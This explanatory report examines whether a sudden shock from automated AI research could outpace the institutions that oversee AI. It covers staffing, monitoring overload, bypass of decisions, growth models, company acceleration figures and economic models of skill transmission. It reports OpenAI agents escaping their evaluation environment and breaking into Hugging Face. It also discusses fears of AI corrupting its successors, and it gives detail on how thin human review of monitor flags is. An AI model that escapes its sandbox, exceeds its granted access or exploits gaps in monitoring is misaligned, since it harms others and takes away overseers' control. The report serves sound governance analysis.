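# Could a sudden technological shock weaken human institutions' ability to oversee AI?

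## What overseeing AI requires and how a shock could weaken it

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems can do and how they behave, judging whether the risks are acceptable, and changing or stopping a system when they are not. The companies that build AI do much of this themselves, and government testing institutes, regulators, legislatures, courts and independent evaluators do the rest. All of them depend on people who understand the technology, leaders who can make decisions and organisations that can carry out those decisions. A technological shock is a change in what technology can do that arrives faster than institutions normally adjust. It could reduce overseers' capacity, or leave it intact but far too small for the job.

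### The work and who does it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop. Overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene if necessary. The intervention changes the system, and monitoring starts again. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, this loop is spread across many organisations. They find out what companies are building, test it, decide whether to allow it, and enforce the decision.

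Regulators have difficulty seeing what the newest AI models can do, because developers use them internally before releasing them. One answer is to require developers to report problems. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Such duties matter, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, because a regulator cannot enforce rules against dangers it doesn't know about. How much the AI Office learns therefore depends on what counts as a "serious incident".

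Government institutes do some of the testing. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small body within the Commerce Department, examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). Outside evaluators do similar work. Apollo Research planted failures in records of real AI agents' work to find out how many the automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written by Apollo's own staff.

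Companies, legislatures and courts share decisions about AI. A company's executives choose whether to train or release a model, within the rules legislatures have written. According to eTrade for all, a trade-development partnership, the United States has no federal AI law, so states have begun writing their own. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish safety protocols, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states are trying a variety of approaches. Courts decide how far an agency's powers extend. Enforcement ranges from an engineer stopping a program to a state fining a company, and these happen at very different speeds.

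Governments have found it easier to set up oversight bodies than to equip them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November 2026 comparison of countries, found the most progress in institutions and organisation. Technical evaluation and compliance checks were relatively weaker, and incident reporting and emergency response also lagged.

### Expertise, leadership and organisation

Oversight capacity is the expertise, leadership and organisation that let an institution understand AI systems, judge them and enforce its decisions. An institution can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

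Banking supervision before the 2008 financial crisis is an example of missing expertise. The international rules known as Basel II required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), regulators had the authority to demand the models but lacked the technical skill to tell whether they did what the banks claimed. AI regulators start from a similar position. Von Knebel points out in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that private employers outbid them for specialists and that the regulated firms hold almost all the relevant knowledge.

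Some expertise is hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* cites the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who call knowledge explicit if it can be put into words or symbols and passed on in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully formulated, and perhaps nobody can, and people learn it by working beside someone who has it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old designers, building nuclear weapons again would partly mean reinventing them. An AI evaluator's sense of when to distrust a good test score is plausibly tacit. If so, an agency that loses its experienced evaluators cannot recover their skill by hiring newcomers and giving them a manual. The agency can also lose the skill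 while keeping its staff, if they stop practising because a machine does the work (deskilling).

CAISSI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 one lost the job within days of starting, and the next resigned after about three months. As of early November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report; the head of its parent institute was acting director. Scientists can go on testing models under an acting head, but they may find it harder to get a contested finding published or to have someone insist on access that a company would rather not give.

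Oversight also depends on organisation, as an incident disclosed by OpenAI and retold by Pistillo and colleagues illustrates. A monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Some of that time may have been spent working out what the agent was doing, which takes expertise. The rest depends on who may halt a run, whom they must consult and how quickly the order takes effect, so better evaluators would not shorten it.

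### Capability gaps

Economists use "technology shock" for a sudden change in how much an economy can produce from given inputs. Speed matters most to an overseer. When a model gains a dangerous ability, a testing institute has to design a test for it, train people to run the test and debate the threshold. The institute has time to do this if the ability develops over two years, but if it appears in a single release, people are already using the model while the institute does the work.

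A shock of this sort opens or widens a capability gap: the difference between what an AI system or its developer can do and what those supervising it can understand or check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a close relative of this idea as a subtraction,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI can consequentially do in a given deployment at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. The paper offers this as notation only. Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, and the choice of scale would alter both the size of the gap and how fast it seemed to grow. Claims that the gap has "doubled" therefore mean little. Researchers can count narrower things, such as the share of warnings that a person reads or the hours between a warning and a response.

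People can sometimes oversee an AI that is more capable than they are, because checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, a proof-checking program can verify a mathematical argument that its user could never have found. The "oversight gap" matters more directly than the capability gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This gap can widen because overseers lose capacity, because the need for oversight grows, or because an organisation leaves ample capacity unused due to cost or negligence.

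### Depletion, overload and bypass

Depletion is the loss of experts, leaders or working routines that an institution already had. Chan and colleagues describe how automation could cause it inside AI companies. If machines do most of the research, companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of code and systems that lets them notice errors. Institutions can counter depletion by keeping staff and replacing those who leave. To preserve tacit skills, they need to hire successors while experienced staff are still there to teach them.

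Overload occurs when demands outgrow an institution's capacity, even if that capacity has not shrunk. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Software filters and summarises the flags first, so those that people do not review still get some scrutiny. One week's figure cannot show a trend, but it does show that the human reviewers have little slack. At 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to work through an incident that raised 5,000 flags needing human review, though Pistillo and colleagues allow that they could speed up in an emergency. Retaining staff does not solve this problem. The institution needs less work, better sorting, tools that let each person handle more, or a reserve it can call on.

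Bypass means that decisions move elsewhere while an institution keeps its formal authority. In 2024, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended judicial deference to expert agencies' readings of vague statutes. The agencies kept their experts, but judges gained the last word on questions those experts used to settle. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) predicts that AI companies would in practice fill the gap left by the agencies. Bypass has already happened in aviation, where Boeing gained the privilege of certifying its own work while the Federal Aviation Administration remained the regulator. Von Knebel links this arrangement to the 737 MAX disasters.

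Decisions inside AI companies may be moving to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic classes 26 per cent of its AI research and development work as led by AI, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. People still supervise that work and approve its outputs, and senior staff still decide whether to train or deploy a model, so AI has so far bypassed human decision-makers only in part. The remedy has to address who has the authority to decide, because adding experts would not reverse the shift. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions that only humans may take and disclose every case in which an AI agent took one.

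Overload, bypass and depletion can overlap. Overload turns into bypass when reviewers who cannot keep up with AI-generated work approve it without real scrutiny or hand the review to more AI agents. A single event can also be both depletion and bypass. In October 2026 the US administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move would deplete the centre's expertise, though the government as a whole would keep it. If the centre's decisions followed the officials, the move would also be bypass.

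### An invented agency

A hypothetical example helps explain how agencies lose and rebuild capacity. Suppose an agency has 100 experts and 100 units of work a year. Each year, ten experts leave and ten recruits start five years of training. Ten earlier recruits also finish their training each year, so the number of experts stays at 100.

If a shock removes 30 of an agency's 100 experts and doubles its work from 100 units to 200, the number of experts per unit of work falls from 1 to 0.35.

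Depletion accounts for roughly one third of that fall of 0.65 and overload for roughly two thirds, if their effects are averaged over the two possible orders. Losing the 30 experts alone would have lowered the ratio by 0.30, to 0.70, and doubling the work alone would have lowered it by 0.50, to 0.50. These separate falls add up to 0.80, more than the combined fall of 0.65, because each does less damage once the other has happened. Averaging over the two orders attributes about 0.225 of the fall to depletion and about 0.425 to overload. An agency that only replaced the 30 people it lost would raise the ratio only to 0.50, because it would still have twice the work.

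Suppose instead that it immediately doubles its intake to 20 a year. The number of experts doesn't rise for the first five years, because only the groups of ten already in training qualify in that time. After that, 20 qualify and ten leave each year, so the total rises by ten a year.

| Years after the shock | Experts | Experts per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 70 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.50 |
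| 13 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 200 | 1.00 |

The agency therefore needs eight years to regain its old headcount and 18 to regain its old ratio. These figures optimistically assume that ten people leave each year however large the agency grows. If a tenth of the staff leave each year instead, the agency is back to 100 experts in the seventh year, but growth then slows. The agency takes about 22 years to reach 180 experts and never quite reaches the 200 needed to regain the old ratio. The figures also assume that 70 experts can teach 100 trainees as well as 100 experts used to teach 50, and that the work stays at 200 units. If the work grew by ten units a year, the ratio would still be below 0.6 when the 200th expert qualified.

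Bypass either does not affect this calculation or improves the result. If the government quietly gave half the agency's cases to another office, experts per unit would double to 0.70, so the agency would look healthier on paper even though it had a smaller role.

### The chain that evidence has to support

The claim that a shock could undermine AI oversight has four steps: a shock occurs, it reduces capacity relative to need, nobody repairs the loss in time, and oversight of AI fails as a result. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) maps the route from a new AI capability to social harm in a similar way, to find places to interrupt it. Separating the steps also shows how doubts about each one compound. Someone who gave each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would give the whole chain a 24 per cent chance.

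The extreme case of a shock is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research until years of advances take months or less, as defined in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A smaller jump could also count as a shock if it outpaced the institutions that oversee AI. Impressive capabilities alone do not show that those institutions have been outpaced.

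A shock could increase or reduce oversight capacity, because AI also helps overseers. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on measuring automation, note that AI can free researchers' time for checking, that AI agents leave far fuller records of their work than people do, and that they can be monitored continuously, which human staff would not accept. In the invented agency, a dependable tool that let each expert do twice as much would raise effective capacity from 0.35 to 0.70 without new hires. Evidence of more work or fewer people is therefore incomplete without measures of how much the tools add and how often they are wrong.

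How quickly oversight must be repaired depends on the task. A misbehaving AI agent must be stopped within minutes or hours, while an agency drafting a safety standard may have a year. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. They warn that AI could create problems faster than society can implement solutions, and that some damage may be permanent even if the lapse is brief.

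The final step is the hardest to demonstrate because oversight fails for many reasons. CAISSI's directors left within months of each other, but the public account does not link their departures to a leap in technology. By that account, the Basel II regulators never understood the banks' models, so a shock could not have taken that understanding away. To attribute a failure to a shock, a study has to show that the institution was doing the job beforehand, or would have done it, and that it failed because its capacity shrank or no longer matched the task. If a company had enough reviewers but chose to skip the review, that choice caused the failure.

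## The argument that fast AI progress could outrun its overseers

AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. If AI took over most of this research and development, it would speed up the work that produces its successors, and capabilities could then grow faster than institutions can respond. Chan and colleagues make this case in detail in their September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which are trying to automate this research.

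Experts disagree about how likely such an acceleration is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions some who regard AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software. It still concludes that automated AI research could bring a "major strategic surprise".

### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Better AI gives a company a larger research workforce, because the company can run many copies of a system and each copy works faster than a person. That workforce improves the AI's software (its data, algorithms and code). The company can put the improved system to work on research almost immediately, which enlarges the workforce again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on what better software could achieve by itself, because new hardware takes years to manufacture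 and install.

The automated workforce could be very large. By one estimate, OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies employ thousands. The 20 million figure assumes that AI matches top human researchers and costs no more to run than today's systems. It also counts hours of labour rather than useful results, and millions of similar agents might duplicate one another's work.

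### Returns to research effort

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a single number, r, the "returns to research effort". Loosely, r is how many times software quality doubles when research labour doubles. They derive its role from a common equation in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

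Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ reflects how much extra labour helps, and β reflects how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, that rate falls.

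Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, with central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate for the efficiency of AI training, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

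The uncertainty in these estimates greatly affects how much time overseers would have. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent intervals extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. If λ were 0.8 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.79 and each doubling would take about 16 per cent longer than the last. The same nine doublings would then take about six and a half years instead of 17 months.

The estimates could also be biased. They come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. They mostly exclude improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill had to approximate research labour by counting the people who published papers. The equation also fails at the extreme, because with these values infinitely many doublings would fit into about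 19 months. The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, a point that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached.

### What could slow the loop

The value of r accounts for diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues discuss three other obstacles: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them.

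Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. But small experiments sometimes predict results at large scale, and nobody has shown how far such predictions can be extended. Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can learn from their own attempts instead, since a computer can check the answers. In biology, feedback is much slower and more expensive.

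Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which limits how fast AI can progress. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time that would save.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the best outside study of these limits, spending 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at the company in the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

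Some of the tasks that are hard to automate are oversight tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. Suppose review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then runs about 3.6 times as fast, and review takes up 71 per cent of the new total time. Even if the other work took no time at all, the project would run only five times as fast. A company in a hurry would therefore gain most by shortening review, so competition would put the most pressure on a step that also protects human control.

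### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research AI does, how often it succeeds and how quickly their models improve. Only the speed of improvement shows directly whether a shock is under way.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index behind the company's estimate that AI leads 26 per cent of its AI R&D work. "Leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI collaborates or leads on more than 90 per cent of the work and is fully autonomous on none of it. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry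 has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

OpenAI measures whether its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, complete the jobs its researchers give them. It published the first results in September in *Research acceleration* (2026) and newer ones in its November update. The main source on Anthropic's speed of improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

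| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of AI R&D that AI leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Mint |
| OpenAI: tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents complete unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents complete unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | OpenAI |
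| Anthropic: growth of benchmark scores, relative to the rate before October 2025 | 1.0 | 1.9 (October 2026) | Infobae |

OpenAI's averages combine widely varying results. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

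METR puts the plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. However, the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR gave little weight to polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times faster. In a July note, METR (2026) had explained why such numbers mislead. AI can make people more than 20 times faster at writing code they would never otherwise have written, but that code may be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. Research also depends on computing power, so the note's author guessed that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would only about double the overall pace.

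OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the same kind of index, compared with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI measured across the industry from late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17 per cent faster, although the two rates cover different models and periods. The two companies' figures support a real acceleration, nearly twofold at one and much smaller at OpenAI. They do not yet show the self-sustaining growth in Chan and colleagues' model, where each doubling comes sooner than the last.

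### Three ways oversight could weaken

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would overload society by leaving it less time to adapt. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up attack and defence together. In biology, it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

Suppose a testing institute needs six months to develop a test for a new AI ability. At the 1.9-fold pace METR estimated for Anthropic, AI would make about 11 months of progress at the old rate during that time. At the tenfold pace in the model, it would make five years of progress at today's rate. An institute could plausibly cope with the 1.9-fold pace by hiring, or by using AI to write tests faster. At the tenfold pace, many tests would be obsolete before anyone had run them.

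Overseers may also find it hard to tell when the acceleration has begun. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

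People could also lose the involvement and expertise they need to find faults in AI systems, a process called depletion. OpenAI's September report contains a small sign of how this might begin. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell. OpenAI interprets this as a bottleneck easing, and researchers probably do get faster answers from agents. But newcomers can also pick up tacit knowledge from experienced staff at such sessions. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI's researchers have become worse at spotting errors.

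AI already does most of the routine monitoring of AI systems. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, blocking about one decision in 47,000. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They fear that a system with harmful aims could corrupt the development of its successors or escape its test environment. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs during an evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

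Companies can also add oversight capacity. Staff time spent on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 per cent between January and September, as the company hired people and existing researchers changed roles. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident, so in this case a visible failure led a company to add capacity. It is unknown whether that capacity kept up with the growing number of agents.

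Fast AI progress could also erode checks on power by letting some actors bypass them. Courts, legislatures, companies and states can restrain one another only while none of them can think and act far more effectively than the rest. An actor with secret access to much better AI might persuade key officials, gain a military advantage or run parts of a government without the people whose cooperation this now requires.

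The 2026 evidence is relevant to only one condition for this, unequal access. Anthropic's acceleration comes from models it has not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping it from a regulator that could protect it.

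### Political attention and the state

Experts who understood the danger would still need politicians' attention. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that human-level AI would disrupt politics just as governments faced their most important decisions about even more powerful systems. Job losses could push voters towards drastic policies, unequal access to AI could bring countries into conflict, and institutions could move too slowly to keep up with the technology. Leicht expects legislators to face so many alarms about so many issues that they would struggle to tell which ones mattered. Even if they noticed the "wake-up call" that people often hope will get them to act, it might come too late to build the capacity to respond.

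This mechanism overloads leaders rather than technical staff, so hiring more evaluators would do little to help. Leicht expects the move from human-level to superhuman AI to take years and explicitly sets aside a rapid intelligence explosion, so his mechanism could weaken oversight even if r is below 1. He supports it mainly by historical analogy, such as the difficulty of making sound policy during the industrial upheavals of the mid-1800s. Disruption can also focus attention, and he offers no way to predict which effect would be stronger.

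Samuel Hammond, who later co-wrote the intelligence explosion paper, predicted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that the shock from AI would make slower governments fragment or retreat to a few core functions. In his scenario for the early 2030s, regulators cannot track a rapidly growing economy and lawsuits written with AI swamp the courts, so people turn to private arbitration and private safety ratings instead.

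Hammond uses the taxi trade as a small-scale example. In New York, he writes, taxis fell from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years as ride-sharing apps grew, and control of the market shifted from a public commission to private platforms. The case shows that users can abandon a regulated system faster than officials adapt. It is less convincing as a model for overseeing AI, because passengers switched to a service they liked better and could judge for themselves. The public cannot easily judge whether a frontier model is safe, and the companies that might replace the regulator would include those it was meant to regulate. Hammond also describes this future as the result of the US government changing little or not at all, so reform could prevent it.

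### Would slow adoption leave enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that fast research means fast upheaval. In their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through society. They expect the last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for almost 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers.

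Safety slows adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not let them learn from unlimited crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence and expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

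METR's finding of a near doubling does not refute them, because it concerns methods and rests on tasks that are easy to check, which they regard as a poor guide to professional work. Chan and colleagues themselves accept part of the point, acknowledging that experiments, supply chains and regulation could stop even superhuman AI from greatly accelerating technology in general.

The main disagreement is over whether AI has to spread through society before it can escape oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use their best systems internally first. Adoption inside these companies has taken months. Between June and mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI went from working less time than the human staff to working three times as much. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during internal testing, before the agents had reached any customer. For AI companies, then, the 2026 evidence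 counts against a timetable of decades. It provides little evidence about hospitals, courts or factories, because software research is about the easiest place to introduce AI.

Slow adoption could even make oversight harder. A government agency has to change its procurement, training and legal procedures before it can use AI to inspect AI, while a developer can give its staff a new model the day it is ready. If both behave as Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary organisations to, the developer's head start grows. Some of the limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also depend on working regulators. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's control of medical devices as one reason risky uses spread slowly. If a shock weakened such agencies, adoption might speed up, although many buyers would still avoid unreliable products.

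### Could oversight erode without a shock?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI never made a sudden leap. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI did the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, that reason would weaken, and votes and consumer choices might not be enough to replace it.

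Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on close human supervision would fall behind one that let AI decide, and employers face rules and taxes on human labour that do not apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take it over. Skills could therefore start to decline before AI could do the job. Graduates might, for example, stop training as evaluators for an AI regulator because they expected the career to disappear.

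A defender of the shock argument can answer that speed still matters because slow damage leaves time for repair. An agency that needs eight years to train replacements can survive a decline spread over 20 years if it notices in time. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing may not be enough. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This makes protective laws harder to pass and the companies richer. Growth could look healthy throughout, so there might be no crisis to unite people.

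The two accounts imply different outcomes if AI progress slows. Institutions should be able to catch up if speed is the main problem. But if the main problem is competition, companies would keep handing work to the AI they already had, and human involvement would continue to shrink.

OpenAI's staff survey gives some support to the competitive account. The median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer shows how highly research teams value agents relative to people. The company's growing safety effort shows that managers can resist competitive pressure, at least for a time. So far the two explanations are hard to separate, because AI improved and companies delegated more work to it during the same few months.

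## Economic models of how expertise stops being passed on

Economists have recently modelled several ways a field could stop producing new experts while its current ones are still working. Their models describe firms and whole economies, but an AI testing institute also depends on experienced people training their successors.

### Fewer apprentices for the best experts

Junior bankers, lawyers and doctors pick up tacit knowledge while doing routine work for an expert. Ide (2026) models this arrangement in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. In the model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as their mentor.

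Novices would pay to work for the top experts, but they have no money. They cannot borrow it because a lender can neither verify tacit knowledge nor repossess it. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, so the top experts have more applicants than places. These experts take on only as many novices as their routine work requires. When machines take over some of that work, the experts take on fewer novices, even if the lost training would have been worth more to later generations than the machines save now.

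The displaced novices do not become unemployed. They work for weaker experts, learn less and later have less to teach. Skills therefore grow more slowly even though the number of entry-level jobs has not changed. Ide's expression for long-run growth per period is

1 + g = (N − I)^θ

Here N is the number of routine tasks in a project and I is the number that machines do, so N − I is the number of novices each expert needs. The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, measures how far ahead of the rest the best experts are.

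A small example shows where the expression comes from. Suppose each expert needs two novices and every generation is the same size. Then only half of the experts have anyone to teach, and competition ensures that these are the more skilled half. Suppose also that one expert in k² has at least k times the minimum skill, which corresponds to θ = 0.5. The least skilled expert in the top half therefore has 1.41 times the minimum skill, because 1/1.41² is one half. Every novice learns from someone at least that skilled, so the next generation's minimum is 1.41 times the old one. Ide's expression gives the same answer, since 2^0.5 = 1.41.

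| Novices per expert | Share of experts who teach | Growth per period, wide spread of skill (θ = 0.5) | Growth per period, narrow spread (θ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 41% | 19% |
| 1.7 | 59% | 30% | 14% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 10% | 5% |

The drop from 1.7 novices to 1.2 comes from Ide's illustration of an automation shock, in which θ is 0.5. Output rises by 68 per cent at first, because machines are twice as productive as novices at the newly automated tasks and the freed novices let more experts set up teams. Two periods later, output is still 19 per cent higher than it would have been without the shock. In the third period it falls just below the no-shock path, and the gap then widens. Ide's discount rate suggests that a period lasts about ten years, so judged by output alone, the shock would look beneficial for more than two decades.

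Automation could also increase training if it saves experts time and so lets each of them run more projects. If a project needs 1.2 novices instead of 1.7, an expert has to run 42 per cent more projects to train as many people as before, and an expert who runs twice as many projects trains more people. Ide shows that the extra projects do not make up for the fewer novices on each one if machines are only slightly better than novices, or if supervising the remaining novices is what takes up the expert's time. Similarly, a tool that runs routine tests would let an AI evaluator take on more trainees only if checking the tool's work did not use up the time it saved.

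Ide's result depends on some experts being enormously better than others. If skill is more evenly spread, growth from copying the best experts declines to zero with or without automation, so there is less growth to lose. In an extension of the model, automating tasks does no harm if novices learn nothing from them. Ide adds that AI might teach some tacit knowledge by giving novices examples and guidance on demand, but the main model leaves this out.

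### When people have less reason to learn

In Ide's model, novices want to learn but lose access to the best teachers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead models people who could learn but have less reason to.

In the model, general knowledge is shared by a whole community, while context-specific knowledge concerns one case. A doctor needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this particular patient. Investigating an odd case produces both kinds of knowledge, since it helps the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. But the doctor's reward comes from the patient's case, and the benefit of the general knowledge goes mostly to others. If AI gives accurate advice about the case, the doctor has less reason to investigate and so contributes less to general knowledge.

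General knowledge also goes out of date. In simplified notation, the model's rule for how much one generation passes to the next is

X_next = 1 / (s + 1/(X + c))

where X is the precision of general knowledge, c is what the current generation's effort adds, and s is how much the world changes between generations. With s = 0.1 and c = 5, for example, X stays at 5. If c halves permanently, X falls to about 3.9 and stops there.

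A collapse therefore requires a feedback loop. When people have less general knowledge, learning about their own case is less useful to them, so they make less effort and the stock of general knowledge shrinks again. This spiral continues to zero if the elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly effort responds to reward, is above 4. When the stock is small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people would still make about half their previous effort, more than the quarter needed, so the stock would recover. With an elasticity of 6, they would make only about an eighth, so it would keep shrinking.

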